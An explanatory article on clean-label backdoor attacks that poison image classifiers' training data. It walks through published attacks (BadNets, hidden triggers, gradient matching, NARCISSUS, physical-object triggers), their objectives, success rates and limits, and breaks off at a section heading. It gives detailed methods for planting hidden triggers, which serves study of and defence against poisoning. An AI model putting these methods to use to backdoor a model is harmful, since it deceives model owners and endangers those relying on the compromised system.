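# Backdoors planted by small changes to training data, and their likeness to adversarial examples

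## What a backdoor planted by small changes to training data is

In machine learning, a backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object or phrase the attacker has chosen. On any other input, the model works as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the model's training data, which is a form of data poisoning. In the subtlest version, the attacker changes a few training samples so slightly that they still look ordinary, and leaves their labels correct. Researchers have studied this mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

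The way people now build datasets gives attackers an opportunity. Conventional computer security uses firewalls, passwords and encryption to keep outsiders away from a system. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues observed in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that dataset builders, by contrast, often gather material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An attacker can therefore leave altered pictures online and wait for a program to collect them. Data curation (the collecting, filtering, labelling and inspecting that come before training) increasingly runs without a person looking at each picture.

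### One picture, from upload to mistake

Suppose a company trains a classifier on colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, that thousands of people have uploaded. The classifier sorts pictures into ten classes, including cats and dogs. Each training sample is a picture and a label that names its class. An attacker uploads some photographs of cats after changing the pixel values in each one by a few levels of brightness. The pictures still show cats, so whoever labels them will write "cat". These pictures are the poisoned samples, and "cat" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the classifier to assign to other pictures.

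The company then trains its model, which means adjusting the model's parameters, θ, to make the training loss as low as possible. The loss L(x, y, θ) measures how badly the model does on picture x with label y, and the training loss is its average over all n samples. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the outcome as

θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

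The poisoned cat pictures count in this sum in the same way as the clean pictures. They may even count for more, since the usual training procedure gives extra weight to samples the model still does poorly on.

The model turns each picture into a representation, a vector of internal activations, and its last layer sorts these vectors into classes. Two pictures can look the same to a person but have quite different representations. The attacker exploits this difference. The altered pictures of cats still look like cats, but training on them leads the model to connect the trigger with the label "cat".

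Once the model is in use, the attacker pastes a small coloured patch on a photograph of a dog and submits it. The model classifies it as a cat, although it classifies the same photograph without the patch as a dog. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, built this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. They altered 1% of the training pictures, and the resulting model put 85.27% of the pictures with the patch in the target class.

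That percentage is the attack success rate. Turner and colleagues define it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class | y ≠ target class ]

where f is the trained model and T is the operation that adds the trigger. The condition after the bar leaves out pictures that belong to the target class anyway, because a patched cat that comes out as a cat proves nothing. Published rates do not always follow this definition. Souri and colleagues tested pictures from a single source class in each experiment (only dogs, say), chose the pairs of classes at random, and warn that results vary widely from one pair to another. Their 85% is an average over such pairs and should not be read as the chance that any picture at all will flip.

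### What a held-out test set measures

Before using a model, its owner normally checks it on a held-out test set of pictures that weren't used in training. Those pictures don't carry the trigger, so the check measures clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker takes care to preserve. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which started this field, planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17% higher than in an honest model, and in some cases slightly lower. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Souri and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 92.16%, and no owner would reject a model over differences this small.

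Some backdoored models are less accurate on clean inputs than models trained on clean data. Souri and colleagues altered 0.05% of the pictures in ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, and their two poisoned models scored 67.84% and 68.60%, while the clean ones scored 69.76% and 71.88%. One of the street-sign models that Gu and colleagues poisoned recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the clean baseline, although its average over all signs fell by just three points. To notice either gap, the owner would need an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, but an owner who had that data would have used it in the first place.

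*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from two other kinds of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's overall error, while targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify chosen samples that carry no trigger. An accuracy check has a fair chance of catching indiscriminate poisoning, because its purpose is to lower accuracy.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

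In both backdoors and adversarial examples, a modest change to a picture makes a model get it wrong, so people easily confuse the two. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a test sample modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it or misbehaves. The attacker looks for an existing weakness in a finished model, which may not have been tampered with. A backdoor attacker acts earlier, changing what the model learns to create a weakness that it would not otherwise have.

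The backdoor attacker must also act twice, first planting samples in the training data and later putting the trigger in front of the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. But the attacker can choose the trigger. Gu and colleagues contrasted this with a sticker attack on street-sign classifiers that have no backdoor, in which the attacker has to find a pattern that happens to fool the model. A backdoored classifier will respond to an ordinary yellow Post-it note if it has learned that trigger. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat them specially.

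The altered training samples resemble adversarial examples more closely. Attackers often compute the faint changes with the same methods that produce adversarial examples, and under the same kind of limit on their size.

### How small a small change is

That limit is the perturbation bound, written ε. It caps the difference between the original sample and the altered one, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the difference. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

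An ℓ2 bound of 300, spread evenly over 3,072 values, allows a root-mean-square change of 300/√3,072, or about 5.4 levels per value. An ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, which applies to pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, allows a change of up to 16 levels on every value. An attacker who used all of it would produce an ℓ2 change of 16 × √3,072, or about 887, which is roughly three times the bound of 300 even though 16/255 looks far smaller.

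The two norms also permit different kinds of change. Under an ℓ2 bound of 300, the attacker could change one value from 0 to 255 and still alter others. The ℓ∞ bound forbids such a large change to any one value but allows a small change to every value in the picture. An ℓ2 bound is also hard to interpret without the picture's size. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, a bound of 300 spread evenly allows a change of less than one level per value.

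Attack papers commonly treat changes of up to 16/255 as invisible. But Souri and colleagues cite earlier work in which human inspectors picked out poisoned samples, so they repeated their experiment under tighter bounds. Fainter changes gave a weaker backdoor, at least with this method. The attack success rate fell from 85.27% at 16/255 to 63.31% at 12/255 and 37.32% at 8/255.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

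A dirty-label attack adds a trigger to training samples and gives them false labels. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto images of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. Each of the three resulting models classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Dirty-label attacks work very well, but a person who looks at a poisoned sample can see both the patch and the wrong label.

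**A faint trigger in correctly labelled samples.** Turner and colleagues kept the trigger in the training pictures but left the labels true, which makes the attack clean-label (they call it "label-consistent"). They replaced the original trigger, a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in a corner of the picture, with a version that only lightens or darkens the existing pixels, by as little as 16 levels. They also had to perturb the rest of the picture, because a model that can recognise a bird without the trigger gains little from learning it. The stated perturbation bound, ε, covers only this second change, so it can understate how much the attacker has altered. The attacker can still show the trigger at full strength when the model is in use, where nobody may be checking. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) describes an attack that generates a different invisible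 trigger for each picture.

**A hidden trigger.** *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. The poisoned samples look like the target class and carry its label, but a faint perturbation of at most 16 levels per value moves their representations close to those of triggered pictures from another class. The attacker keeps the trigger secret until the model is in use. In one test, a patch covering less than 2% of the picture cut accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%. The conditions favored the attacker, because the classifier had only two classes and, in the main experiments, the training set held 100 poisoned pictures for every 800 clean ones of the target class.

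The standard definitions do not quite cover a hidden trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor pattern that the attacker adds to both the poisoned samples and the test samples, and Cinà and colleagues also describe poisoned samples that contain the trigger. A hidden trigger appears only in the test input, so a reviewer who searches the training data for a recurring patch will not find it.

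### What the attacker knows and controls

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers by capability and by knowledge. Capabilities include control of the training data, the test data, the model's parameters and the source code. A clean-label attack is defined by a restriction NIST calls "label limit", which means the attacker cannot set the labels. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its data and architecture (the layout of the network), a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. The four attacks described so far make very different assumptions.

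| | Gu and colleagues | Turner and colleagues | Saha and colleagues | Souri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the training samples | Visible | Visible or faint | Absent | Absent |
| Labels of poisoned samples | False | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Where the victim's model comes from | The attacker trains it | The victim trains it on poisoned data | The victim fine-tunes a pretrained model | The victim trains it from scratch |
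| What the attacker knows | The whole training process, but not the victim's validation data | Architecture, training method and the kind of data | The pretrained model | The training data, and in some tests the architecture |

The attacker in *BadNets* supplies the trained model rather than just contributing data. The victim has outsourced training or downloaded a finished model, and the attacker may change the data, the training settings or the parameters. Vetting a dataset gives no protection against this attacker, since the trainer can add false samples after the owner has approved the dataset. According to Turner and colleagues, Xinyun Chen and colleagues adapted the method, also in 2017, to an attacker who can influence only the training data.

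The success of a backdoor attack depends heavily on whether the victim fine-tunes a model or trains one from scratch. Fine-tuning here means keeping the representations of a pretrained model and training only a new classifier on top, so an attacker who has the same public model knows in advance how the victim's model will represent each picture. The attacker lacks this knowledge when the victim trains from scratch. Souri and colleagues tested the 2019 hidden-trigger method on models trained from scratch, and it succeeded 4.09% of the time on average. The method of Turner and colleagues averaged 3.66%, though the testers had to fade its patterns below their intended strength to fit the 16/255 bound. Souri and colleagues' own attack averaged 80.47% in the same comparison.

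An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a surrogate in its place. The success rate of 85.27% comes from a grey-box test, in which the surrogate and victim shared an architecture and differed only in their random starting values. When Souri and colleagues prepared the samples on one surrogate and tried them on two other architectures, success dropped to 29.10% and 31.96%. When they used several surrogates, none with the victim's architecture, it ranged from 42.40% to 63.11%. Turner and colleagues defend the stronger assumption that the attacker has full knowledge, arguing that most people use the same few architectures and training methods, and that public datasets exist for most kinds of input.

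Even the black-box figures are for a well-informed attacker, because the surrogate models were trained on the clean version of the victim's training set. That is realistic if the victim starts from a public dataset. If the dataset is private and the attacker has never seen it, the published rates are probably too high.

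## How slightly altered samples teach a model a trigger

The simplest clean-label attack stamps the trigger on pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, but it hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 in 2019, stamping 1,250 of the 5,000 training pictures in a class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, stamping 75 of the 50,000 pictures in the whole training set produced a very effective backdoor.

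In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found the same gap with only 25 stamped pictures. The attack succeeded 88.12% of the time with false labels and 2.60% with true ones. To get above 90% with true labels, they had to stamp about 70% of the target class. By then the model's accuracy on clean pictures of that class had dropped from 94% to around 85%, which an owner could notice by checking each class separately. When Turner and colleagues stamped every picture in the target class, the model misclassified the entire class whenever the trigger was missing.

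### Why a model mostly ignores the trigger

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry explain in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier draft of the 2019 study, that a model can classify a stamped picture of a cat labelled "cat" without using the stamp. This trigger appears in only a few pictures, so training associates it only weakly with the label.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how weak the association is. Suppose it has to tell cats from dogs. It multiplies each feature xⱼ of a picture by a weight wⱼ, adds up the products to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability that the picture shows a cat, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a picture labelled "cat", the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to a weight is

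∂L/∂wⱼ = −(1 − p) xⱼ

Training moves each weight against this derivative, so a picture's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − p. We can treat the trigger as a feature that equals 1 in stamped pictures and 0 in all others. A stamped picture of a cat that the model already classifies at p = 0.99 pulls on the trigger's weight with a strength of 0.01, while a stamped picture at p = 0.1 pulls with a strength of 0.9, ninety times as much. A stamped dog falsely labeled "cat" has a low p like this until the model learns the trigger, because nothing else in the picture supports the label.

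At the start of training, p is low for every picture, so the trigger gains a little weight even from correctly labelled cats. But ears and whiskers appear in thousands of pictures and the trigger in only a few dozen, so the natural features gain weight faster and soon bring p close to 1. After that, the trigger gains almost nothing. A deep network is more complicated because it also learns its own features, but with the usual loss function the same factor of 1 − p appears at its last layer.

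The attacker needs the trigger to have a large weight. Once the model is in use, the trigger has to appear on a dog and, according to the earlier draft, overpower every natural feature of the dog. Suppose the logistic model gives a dog a 1% probability of being a cat, a score of about −4.6. A trigger with a weight of 0.5 raises the score to −4.1 and the probability to 1.6%. The trigger needs a weight above 4.6 to make "cat" the more likely answer.

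Researchers still treat this competition as the central difficulty. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that a clean-label trigger must compete with the natural content of the target class during training, and that most effective attacks use some form of optimisation to win. Four designs have shaped the field.

### Making the rest of the picture hard to classify

If the trigger gains weight in proportion to 1 − p, an attacker can try to lower p. Turner and colleagues do so by altering the picture underneath the trigger. They take a separate classifier of their own, with parameters θ, and look for

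x_adv = arg max over x′ of L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker alters the original picture x, within the perturbation bound, so that their classifier does as badly as possible on it. The same objective produces ordinary adversarial examples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker then adds the trigger to the altered picture, keeps the true label y and puts the picture in the training set. If the picture shows a cat, little in the altered cat now supports the label "cat", so a model training on it can reduce its loss more easily by relying on the trigger.

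Training on 75 pictures altered within an ℓ2 bound of 300 raised the attack success rate above 50% for half of the ten classes. Stamping the trigger on the same number of otherwise unaltered pictures had no effect. Accuracy on clean inputs did not visibly change.

The researchers also tested the explanation directly by tracking the loss on 300 poisoned automobile pictures throughout training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same pictures stayed high to the end, even though the model classified ordinary test pictures well. So the model was labelling these pictures by their trigger and had learned little from the automobiles in them.

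Making a picture harder to classify is not enough to make it a good poisoned sample. Turner and colleagues also tried blending pictures part of the way towards another class with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces artificial images. These blends were harder to classify too, but they planted weaker backdoors than adversarial perturbations did. The researchers suggest that the blends are blurry and contain little evidence for any class, so even a weak association with the trigger is enough to label them. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class. To label such a picture correctly, the model must give the trigger enough weight to override that evidence, as the trigger must later do when it is added to a picture of another class, such as a dog. An experiment with random noise fits this account, since a little noise under the trigger strengthened the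 attack and a lot ruined it.

The trigger still has to be in the training pictures, which limits the attack in two ways. With the faint 16-level trigger, 75 poisoned pictures were no longer enough, and the researchers needed about 300. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, though, showing it at full strength on test pictures raised success to nearly 100%. The random flips and crops that most training pipelines apply also made a trigger in one corner essentially useless, but a trigger repeated in all four corners worked better with them than without. Turner and colleagues conjecture that varied pictures are harder to learn, which again makes the model rely more on the trigger.

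The attacker also needs a classifier that works on similar pictures, and training one requires pictures from the other classes as well. This classifier can differ considerably from the victim's. One with a very different architecture, trained on another dataset with the same ten categories, gave a weaker attack that still did far better than plain stamping.

### Matching the representation of a triggered picture

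In the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, the victim trains only a new last layer on top of a public pretrained network. Let f(x) be the representation of picture x, t a picture from the target class (a cat), and s̃ a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on (a dog with a patch). The poisoned sample z is the solution of

arg min over z of ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

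The image z looks almost identical to the cat, but its representation is as close as possible to that of the patched dog. The last layer receives only the representation, so it is trained to associate a vector typical of a patched dog with the label "cat". It learns the same thing from a dirty-label attack, but here a person looking at the picture sees a correctly labelled cat.

As that reasoning implies, the hidden trigger works about as well as a visible trigger with false labels. In the two-class tests on ImageNet pictures, a clean model classified 98.7% of the patched source pictures correctly. After training with 100 poisoned pictures, accuracy on the patched pictures fell to 43.7% for the hidden trigger and 42.4% for the dirty-label attack of Gu and colleagues. With 400 poisoned pictures, accuracy was 21.4% and 22.3%, respectively.

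Matching one poisoned picture of a cat to one patched picture of a dog would teach the model little about other dogs. Saha and colleagues therefore used many source pictures and many positions of the patch, and the trigger then worked on unseen pictures wherever they pasted it. In a model with 20 classes, the trigger moved 69.3% of the pictures from one chosen source class into the target class, but only 30.7% when the pictures could come from any class. The researchers attribute the drop to the difficulty of representing patched pictures of everything from can openers to dogs with a small set of poisoned pictures.

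The attack also depends on the victim leaving the network largely unchanged. Saha and colleagues matched representations at an earlier layer and compared a victim who retrained only the final layer with one who retrained the last three. Accuracy on patched pictures was 50.4% in the first case and 64.6% in the second, so the backdoor weakened as the victim retrained more of the network. The backdoor was also weaker when the model had more classes. In a model with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned pictures and 63.4% of the time with 1,000.

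### Matching the training gradient

A victim who trains from scratch gives the attacker no fixed representation to match, because the representations change throughout training. Souri and colleagues start instead from the finished model the attacker wants. Write δᵢ for the change to training picture i, T(x) for picture x with the trigger added, and θ(δ) for the parameters the victim ends up with. The attacker then faces one problem nested inside another:

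minimise over δ the average of L(T(x), target class, θ(δ)) over pictures x of the source class,

where θ(δ) = arg min over θ of Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

The lower line is the victim's ordinary training on a dataset that includes the altered pictures. The upper line is the attacker's goal, which is to find changes that make the resulting model classify dog pictures with the trigger as cats. All but a small share of the δᵢ must be zero, and the rest must stay within the perturbation bound. To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to work out how each changed pixel affects the result of an entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network.

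Souri and colleagues look at single steps of training instead. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g_train be the gradient on the poisoned pictures with their true labels, and g_adv the gradient on triggered source pictures with the target label. The attacker adjusts the poisoned pictures to minimise

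A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so A is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. A small training step of size η along −g_train changes the attacker's loss by roughly −η (g_train · g_adv). When the two gradients point the same way, every step that improves the model on correctly labelled cats also pushes it towards calling a triggered dog a cat, even if the model never sees the trigger during training.

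The cosine depends on the gradients' directions but not their lengths. By the 1 − p rule, a picture that the model already classifies with confidence has a very short gradient, so it moves the parameters little, whatever the gradient's direction. Souri and colleagues therefore chose pictures with large gradients to alter. They also retrained their surrogate model on the poisoned data as they went, because gradients computed on a clean model become inaccurate once the victim's model starts learning from the poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 33.95% of the time without these two additions and 85.27% with them.

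The attack's success depends heavily on how many pictures are altered. In the 2021 experiments, with changes of up to 16/255, the average success rate rose from 24.71% with 50 altered pictures to 49.76% with 100, 72.48% with 250 and 85.27% with 500, which is 1% of the training set. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the pictures gave success rates of 44% on one architecture and 41% on another.

Poisoned pictures can come from outside the target class, so it isn't enough to inspect only the class an attacker is likely to aim at. For example, a correctly labelled picture of a ship can help teach a model to classify a patched dog as a cat. In most of these tests the poisoned pictures all came from the target class, but Souri and colleagues also tried drawing them from every class. The success rate was lower for the same number of pictures, at 41.90%, but it reached 66.51% when they altered 3% of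 the training set.

The attacker has to choose the source class in advance and needs a surrogate trained on pictures of all the classes. Even then, success varies with the pair of classes. Souri and colleagues attribute this partly to very large objects in some classes, which can dominate a picture even when the trigger is there.

### Choosing a trigger that points into the target class

The attacks described so far begin with an arbitrary trigger and look for a way to teach it. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why they need so many poisoned samples, since a random patch has nothing to do with cats. In their 2022 attack the trigger is itself the result of the optimisation:

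δ* = arg min over δ of Σ L(x + δ, target class, θₛ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the attacker's pictures of the target class, and θₛ stands for the parameters of a surrogate model. The solution is a single faint pattern that covers the whole picture and makes the surrogate more confident about every cat picture the attacker adds it to. The attacker adds this pattern to a few cat pictures in the training set and later to pictures of anything else.

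Zeng and colleagues lower the loss on their poisoned pictures, whereas Turner and colleagues raise it. By the 1 − p rule, Zeng and colleagues' samples should have a rather weak effect on the model, so the attack must get its strength from something else. They describe the pattern as the most robust and representative feature of the target class, pointing towards the inside of the class and depending little on where its boundaries with other classes lie. On this account, the model has much less to learn from the poisoned samples, because the pattern already resembles what any model would learn about cats. This also makes the trigger very similar to an adversarial example.

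This attacker needs to know very little. If a face-recognition company collects photographs from its users, for example, a malicious user can alter those of his own face but can't see anyone else's, and may not know who else is in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues assume only that the attacker has his own pictures and some public pictures of the same general kind. They trained the surrogate on the public pictures and then briefly on the target class. On CIFAR-10, even a surrogate never trained on the target class produced a trigger with an 85.88% success rate.

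On CIFAR-10, the full attack succeeded on 97.36% of test pictures with 25 altered training pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, it succeeded on 85.81% with 50 altered pictures, or 0.05% of the set. On PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, it succeeded on 99.89% with three altered pictures out of 12,454. The researchers suggest that a pattern indicating just one face is easier to find because faces are so alike, and that larger pictures leave more room for the pattern. All three rates cover test pictures from every class except the target, which is a harder test than using a single source class.

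The researchers obtained these figures with the trigger magnified threefold on the test pictures, so that it changed pixel values by up to 48 levels, compared with at most 16 in the training pictures. They also used only one target class for each dataset (birds, bullfrogs and the singer Miley Cyrus), so the averages don't show how much success varies between targets.

Yang and colleagues' 2026 preprint dispenses with the surrogate as well, deriving one fixed pattern from a general statistical description of photographs without using any training data. Photographs vary much less in some directions than in others. A faint change in a direction where they vary little stands out, and if every poisoned sample contains the same change, a model can learn it as a shared feature. With changes of at most 10/255, 20 altered pictures on CIFAR-10 gave success rates of up to 95.72%. On a 100-class subset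 of ImageNet, 520 altered pictures, or 0.4%, gave over 83%.

This result complicates Zeng and colleagues' explanation, because the pattern works with very few samples despite having no connection with the target class. Perhaps resembling the class matters less than being distinctive and constant. Yang and colleagues derive the pattern that stands out most under their assumptions, but they rely on experiments to test whether a model learns to associate it with a label, because that depends on the training. In practice, defenders can no longer assume that an attacker is harmless without a surrogate model or pictures from outside the target class.

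### The same attacks under other conditions

Each of these results comes from conditions that favor the attack, and most of the success rates fall sharply under other conditions. In the from-scratch benchmark by Souri and colleagues, where every attack altered 1% of CIFAR-10, the attacks by Saha and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues had average success rates of at most 5.02% on each of the three architectures. In a similar comparison by Zeng and colleagues, which used 25 altered pictures instead of 500, the gradient-matching attack that had done best in the earlier benchmark succeeded only 6% of the time.

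| CIFAR-10 results | In the attack's own paper | Souri and colleagues' benchmark (500 altered pictures) | Zeng and colleagues' comparison (25 altered pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues: hard samples | Over 50% for half the classes, with 75 pictures | 3.66% | 3.21% |
| Saha and colleagues: matched representations | About 82%, two classes, pretrained network | 4.09% | 4.87% |
| Souri and colleagues: matched gradients | 85.27%, with 500 pictures | 80.47% | 6.00% |
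| Zeng and colleagues: trigger fitted to the class | 97.36%, with 25 pictures | Not tested | 97.36% |

The researchers who ran each comparison had also invented the attack that won it. The scores in the last column are also not fully comparable. Zeng and colleagues tested the other two attacks on all non-target classes, but tested those of Saha and colleagues and Souri and colleagues on only one source class, because they regarded both as limited to one. Saha and colleagues had, however, also tried theirs on many classes at once. If anything, this difference in testing makes the 6% look too high. But the 25 pictures were far fewer than Souri and colleagues had designed their attack for, and in their own tests it weakened quickly as the number fell.

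An attack that rarely worked in one experiment can still be dangerous under other training conditions. The 4% rate for matched representations is a poor guide to the risk for a company that retrains only the last layer of a public network, because under those conditions the attack worked about as well as false labels. To judge which published rate applies to a given dataset, a reader needs to know how the model will be trained and how many samples a single contributor could have supplied, and then find the experiment closest to those conditions.

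### Everyday objects as triggers

A digital patch is little use against a live camera, because the attacker would have to alter the picture between the lens and the model. An object in front of the camera avoids this problem, as the Post-it note on the stop sign did in 2017. But attacks with ordinary objects used to depend on false labels, and a reviewer can easily spot photographs of one person in sunglasses labeled with another person's name.

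In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026), Dao, Doan and Wong describe an attack that uses a physical object as the trigger, although the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled and don't show the object. In their example, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system identifies him as the chief executive. The attacker photographs the employee in the sunglasses and uses the photographs to compute faint changes to a few pictures of the chief executive. The photographs of the employee never enter the training set.

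Dao and colleagues treat this as a case of dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a small one that trains a model to nearly the same result. They compress the mislabelled sunglasses photographs that a dirty-label attacker would have used into a handful of altered, correctly labelled pictures. They tried three ways of matching the two sets, by trained parameters, by gradients and by average representations. Gradient matching, which uses the same cosine objective as Souri and colleagues with several refinements, performed best overall.

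The victim in these experiments starts from a pretrained network and retrains either the last layer or the whole network. The figures below are for gradient matching when the victim retrains the whole network, which is harder for the attacker. The baseline is a dirty-label attack that uses the same number of real photographs of the object.

| Trigger | Altered pictures | Gradient matching | Dirty-label photographs |
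|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses (faces) | 30 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard (faces) | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball (cat taken for a koala) | 27 | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Phone (cat taken for a red panda) | 30 | 61.5% | 56.4% |

Sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face, whereas a tennis ball can lie anywhere near a cat and at any distance. Dao and colleagues argue that a model can't learn such a varied trigger by simple memorisation. They say that some thirty mislabelled photographs can't show a phone from every angle, while the optimised changes can draw on features from many more photographs. When they magnified the changes, they could make out the shape of sunglasses on one face and several tennis balls on a koala. The training pictures therefore contain a very faint trace of the trigger's appearance, though not the object itself.

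Their evidence that the attack surpasses dirty-label attacks is weak. For the tennis ball, the gap of 2.3 points is smaller than the spread between the three runs. They tested each trigger on only one randomly chosen pair of classes. They also computed the changes from half of the trigger photographs, then measured success on all of them, including the half already used. The results better support the claim that the attack works with correct labels than the claim that it outperforms dirty-label attacks.

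The choice of pair matters a great deal. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested sunglasses as the trigger on five pairs of people. When they altered 10% of the target person's pictures by at most 8 levels per value, gradient matching succeeded 98% of the time for one pair and never for another. At 16 levels, it succeeded more than 97% of the time for all five pairs. With a tennis ball as the trigger and five target species, the same method at 16 levels succeeded only 10% to 36% of the time. The higher rate in the later paper may be due partly to the refinements and partly to the choice of koalas.

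In both versions, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture. In the 2026 experiments, changes computed on one architecture succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on any other. Changes computed on a mixture of four architectures worked well on three of them and succeeded 37.2% of the time on the fourth, but the victim's architecture was always one of the four.

Everyday objects also bring a risk for the attacker that a secret patch does not. Other people wear sunglasses too, and an employee whom the system keeps mistaking for the chief executive is likely to report it. Dao and colleagues found that unintended objects or people could set off the backdoor by accident. They regard this as a key limitation and tried to reduce it by adding terms to the objective that discourage a response to the trigger on anyone but the attacker.

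Even when the attacker had added no trigger pictures to the training set, the model for one of the five pairs put 26.21% of the sunglasses pictures in the target class, an unusually high success rate. The researchers think this happened because the target person's own eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses in shape and texture, and the model had learned to associate those eyeglasses with that person. An attacker could search a dataset for such coincidences and choose a trigger to match, but a reviewer can also look for them. When Dao and colleagues removed the training pictures with strong trigger-like features, the success rate fell drastically.

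## Why the altered samples behave like adversarial examples

Researchers who say that poisoned samples resemble adversarial examples can mean several things. They may mean that attackers compute both kinds of change by the same method, or that both changes exploit the same features of the data. They may also be comparing a faint trigger to a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single small change that makes a model err on most inputs it is added to. In that case, they mean that the trigger affects a backdoored model as the perturbation affects an ordinary one. An attack can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, so each needs its own evidence.

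### The same method

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) made training data with the same ordinary search for adversarial examples that Turner and colleagues ran before adding their trigger. They wanted to ruin a model's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. Their full problem has the same nested form as gradient matching, but they avoided the nesting by computing every change against one fixed model already trained on clean data. With changes of up to 8/255 to every training picture, the adversarial examples reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 6.25%, compared with 19.85% for the best earlier poisoning method.

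The clean-label backdoor attacks also search for a small change within a bound, though some aim to raise a loss and others to lower it, match a representation or match a gradient. But this shared method does not explain why the samples work. The earlier method that Fowl and colleagues outperformed still did great damage, even though it makes pictures easier to classify, whereas adversarial examples are harder to classify.

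The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise within the same bound of 8/255, accuracy was still 90.52%, compared with 94.56% for clean training.

### Small in every pixel, large in one direction

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the values vary independently from picture to picture, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. An attacker adds 8/255, or about 0.031, to some values and subtracts it from the rest in a fixed pattern. Each value moves by about 0.13 standard deviations, which is hard to notice.

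Now treat the whole picture as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The length of the shift is

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

If the values are independent, pictures have a standard deviation of 0.25 along every direction, including the direction of the shift. The shift of 1.74 therefore moves a picture by about 7 standard deviations, and hardly any clean picture lies that far out. A classifier that added up the values, each multiplied by the sign of its shift, could separate shifted pictures from clean ones almost perfectly, even though no single value is enough to detect the change.

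Random noise of the same strength typically moves the picture only about 0.13 standard deviations along any direction fixed in advance, because the random pluses and minuses mostly cancel. The aligned pattern moves it 55 times as far. Adversarial examples and faint triggers both use an aligned shift, the first to push a picture across a model's existing decision boundary and the second to mark a picture in a way that a model can learn to recognise.

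Treating pixel values as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. Photographs therefore vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Suppose every pair of values had a correlation of 0.2. Brightening the whole picture by 8/255 would then move it only 0.28 standard deviations, while a shift of the same length in a direction unrelated to brightness would move it nearly 8. Variation in real photographs is even more uneven across directions, so direction matters more than the independent example suggests.

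### Features that people cannot see

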